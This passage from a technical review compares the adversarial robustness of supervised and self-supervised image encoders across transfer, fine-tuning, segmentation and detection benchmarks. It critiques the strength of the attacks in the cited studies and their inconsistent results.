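| CIFAR-10 | Caltech-101 | 39.40% | 39.18% | 42.12% | 62.46% | 62.65% | 66.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | 41.02% | 39.09% | 41.25% | 64.97% | 61.01% | 64.16% |

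With full fine-tuning, ProFeAT's robust accuracy is about three points higher than TRADES's when both are pretrained on CIFAR-10, but only 0.2 points higher when both are pretrained on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 ProFeAT encoder led by eight points on STL-10 under a linear probe, and that lead almost disappears here, as one would expect when fine-tuning on labels can change every weight.

TRADES was a sensible choice for the fine-tuning. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, it worked better overall than classic adversarial training for adapting pretrained networks to new datasets. Its advantage grew with network size and was clearest for convolutional and hybrid networks, while the two losses did equally well on attention-based ones.

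### Whether supervised features are tied to their classes

Supervised features may transfer badly because a network trained to label pictures "dog" or "truck" can discard the differences between dog breeds without becoming less accurate. A later task might need those differences. Label-free training doesn't use classes, so it may preserve more of them.

The BYORL results fit this explanation. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the supervised features do as well as BYORL's on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, but half as well on CIFAR-100, which shares none.

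The ProFeAT results don't consistently fit the idea that unfamiliar classes are the problem. If they were, TRADES should do relatively well on STL-10 after training on CIFAR-10 and badly after training on CIFAR-100. With linear probes, the WideResNet follows this pattern, but ResNet-18 does the reverse, and so does the WideResNet after full fine-tuning. Supervised training on CIFAR-100's finer-grained labels might produce more general features, which could explain the reverse pattern but not the WideResNet's linear-probe scores.

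DeACL also uses no labels, yet its robust accuracy is below that of TRADES in six of the eight transfer comparisons, including all four with full fine-tuning. Leaving out the labels is therefore not enough to make features transfer well. Strong augmentation may matter as much as the absence of labels, since ProFeAT's lead over TRADES on CIFAR-100 itself also depended on it.

A cleaner test would be to train both kinds of encoder on 50 of CIFAR-100's classes, with the same network and augmentation, and fit linear probes for those classes and for the other 50. If supervised features are specific to the training classes, the supervised encoder should lose more accuracy than the self-supervised one on the other 50.

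### Encoders released without adversarial training

Most downloadable pretrained encoders have had no adversarial training. Attacks on them can matter even when they are used without a classifier. Gowal and colleagues used an ordinary BYOL encoder to search CIFAR-10 for the pictures most similar to a photograph of an airplane. The search returned similar-looking pictures for the original photograph, but it returned animals after a change to the photograph that was too small to notice.

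Comparing such encoders answers a different question from the one about adversarial training: whether ordinary training without labels happens to leave a network less fragile than ordinary training with them. The broadest comparison is by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, which appeared at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. They tested one supervised ResNet-50 and seven self-supervised ones, all pretrained on ImageNet:

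- SimCLR and MoCoV3 are contrastive.
- BYOL and DINO match the output of a slowly updated copy of the network.
- SwAV groups pictures into clusters.
- Barlow Twins and VICReg avoid collapse by keeping the features uncorrelated.

They ran 18 attacks that compute a separate change for each picture and 16 that compute a single change to add to every picture. Their PGD attacks have $\ell_\infty$ limits of 0.25 and 1, presumably on the 0-to-255 scale, which would make the larger an eighth of the usual CIFAR limit. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with one column averaging over all 34 attacks. The last column gives average accuracy under the same attacks on nine smaller datasets, with a separate linear probe for each dataset.

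| Encoder | Clean | PGD-20, limit 0.25 | PGD-20, limit 1 | All attacks, ImageNet | All attacks, nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.57% | 42.39% | 1.06% | 40.5% | 40.3% |
| BYOL | 74.57% | 39.63% | 0.65% | 38.9% | 36.6% |
| VICReg | 71.26% | 42.41% | 1.50% | 37.0% | 37.7% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.20% | 42.38% | 1.48% | 36.5% | 37.8% |
| Supervised | 76.13% | 35.26% | 0.37% | 34.5% | 31.2% |
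| DINO | 75.28% | 25.65% | 0.18% | 34.2% | 35.6% |
| SwAV | 75.27% | 26.48% | 0.18% | 32.6% | 32.4% |
| SimCLR | 68.90% | 26.60% | 0.25% | 32.1% | 33.0% |

In Çağatan and colleagues' ImageNet averages, the supervised network ranks in the middle, ahead of DINO, SwAV and SimCLR. These averages only partly support their statement that self-supervised models are consistently more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet. On the nine other datasets the supervised network comes last, with some exceptions. On CIFAR-10, for example, it has the highest accuracy of the eight networks under PGD at the smaller limit.

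The training recipe seems to matter more than whether labels are used. Across three versions of MoCo, the share of clean accuracy lost to the attacks falls from 71% to 52% to 46%, compared with 55% for the supervised network. Architecture matters too. DINO loses 55% with a ResNet-50 and 42% with a larger vision transformer, but MoCoV3 does worse with a transformer than with a ResNet. The study can't isolate the effect of labels because it tests only one supervised network and doesn't control for augmentation, batch size or training length.

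#### After ordinary fine-tuning

Çağatan and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoders on the smaller datasets, using only clean pictures. They report that the gap between self-supervised and supervised encoders narrows considerably. On average, attacks designed for each picture removed 49% of clean accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 60% under linear probes. For universal changes, the figures were 43% after fine-tuning and 49% under linear probes.

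Fine-tuning also changes which encoders are most fragile under picture-specific attacks. With linear probes, the encoders' ranking by losses to these attacks was close to their ranking on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 means the same order). After fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.12. For universal changes, it stayed high, at 0.88.

On CIFAR-10, the gap reversed after fine-tuning. Under FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, the supervised encoder had the highest accuracy of the eight encoders with a linear probe (42.8%) and the lowest after fine-tuning (62.3%). SwAV rose from last (19.4%) to first (79.9%).

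#### Segmentation and detection

Other tests used the encoders as the backbone of larger systems for segmentation and detection. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel and is scored by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. Detection draws boxes around objects and is scored by mean average precision. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The table compares the supervised encoder with the range of the seven self-supervised ones, using scores averaged over seven attacks per task.

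| Task and dataset | Backbone | Supervised, clean | Self-supervised, clean | Supervised, attacked | Self-supervised, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, Pascal VOC | frozen | 74.2 | 75.6–77.9 | 16.5 | 18.8–20.5 |
| Segmentation, Pascal VOC | trainable | 77.4 | 70.3–72.6 | 18.7 | 12.0–16.7 |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | frozen | 62.6 | 58.8–66.5 | 16.1 | 10.1–16.8 |
| Detection, INRIA Person | frozen | 87.7 | 86.6–88.4 | 18.0 | 13.1–22.1 |
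| Detection, INRIA Person | trainable | 86.5 | 88.2–89.7 | 9.9 | 14.6–22.7 |
| Detection, COCO | frozen | 37.0 | 32.2–40.5 | 12.3 | 12.8–18.8 |

In segmentation, neither kind of pretraining has a consistent advantage. Under attack, the supervised encoder comes last on Pascal VOC with a frozen backbone, first with a trainable one, and third of the eight on Cityscapes. For the first-place result, Çağatan and colleagues used a ready-made model because they had trouble reproducing its training. They suggest that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation layers, which would make the choice of encoder less important. The detection results favour self-supervised encoders somewhat more, since the supervised one comes last in two of the three tests.

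### Small limits and weak attacks

None of these encoders is robust in the sense that adversarially trained ones are. Let $r(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify picture $x$, with $r(x) = 0$ if it is already wrong. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy at limit } \varepsilon = \Pr[r(x) > \varepsilon].$$

Suppose $r(x)$ is mostly between 0.1/255 and 0.4/255 for one encoder and between 0.2/255 and 0.8/255 for another. At a limit of 0.25/255, the second looks far more robust, but at 1/255, both have robust accuracy close to zero. Adversarial training on CIFAR tries to raise $r(x)$ above 8/255, 32 times the smaller limit in the ICCV study.

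On ImageNet, the eight encoders differ by up to 17 points under PGD at a limit of 0.25, but all fall to 1.5% or less at a limit of 1. BYORL's ImageNet encoder reaches 43.83% under AutoPGD at 4/255 with a linear layer trained on clean images. With an adversarially trained linear layer and an $\ell_2$ limit of 128/255, it reaches 65.48%, while the ordinary BYOL encoder scores 3.44% under PGD at about the same limit. BYORL's network is four times as wide, but that is unlikely to explain the 62-point difference.

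Some of the attacks were also weak for their perturbation limits. In Çağatan and colleagues' supplement, SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy at a limit of 0.25 is 24.29% under FGSM, 26.60% under PGD with 20 steps and 26.79% with 40. More steps should find more adversarial examples, so PGD's step size was probably unsuitable. On CIFAR-10, at a limit of 1, SimCLR's accuracy is 59.88% under FGSM and 0.03% under PGD.

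A stronger attack gives much lower scores and can shrink the gaps between networks. Gupta and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 0.25/255 on ImageNet networks of the same kinds. BYOL's accuracy was about 17%, less than half its PGD score in the ICCV study, and it led the supervised network by 1.2 points instead of 4.4.

Averaging over attacks hides more of the weakness, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works. Weak attacks raise the 34-attack average. One of them changes a single pixel and leaves the supervised network at 73.27%, close to its clean accuracy of 76.13%.

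### Diffusion features

Image generators are another source of pretrained features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* trains a small classifier on features from a frozen diffusion model, which was trained without labels. The method adds a set amount of noise to an image, passes the noisy image through the denoising network and takes the features from one block.

On CIFAR-10, the results are too inconsistent to rank the features:

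| Classifier on diffusion features | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoPGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, less noise | 77% | 49.19% | 40.93% | 5% |
| Attention layer, more noise | 73% | 39.43% | 44.38% | 56% |

The linear classifier seems robust under PGD-20 but fails almost completely under AutoAttack. The attention classifier appears to do better under AutoAttack than under AutoPGD, which should be impossible in a matched test because AutoAttack includes AutoPGD. Random noise in the features could cause this, as could different settings or test images. The 56% figure is therefore not evidence that diffusion features beat a TRADES network, and the paper places them below the best adversarially trained networks.

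The study also has no matching supervised encoder, so it can't show whether the benefit comes from learning without labels. The newer *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) doesn't test this either, because it compares three ordinary ImageNet networks, none of them self-supervised.
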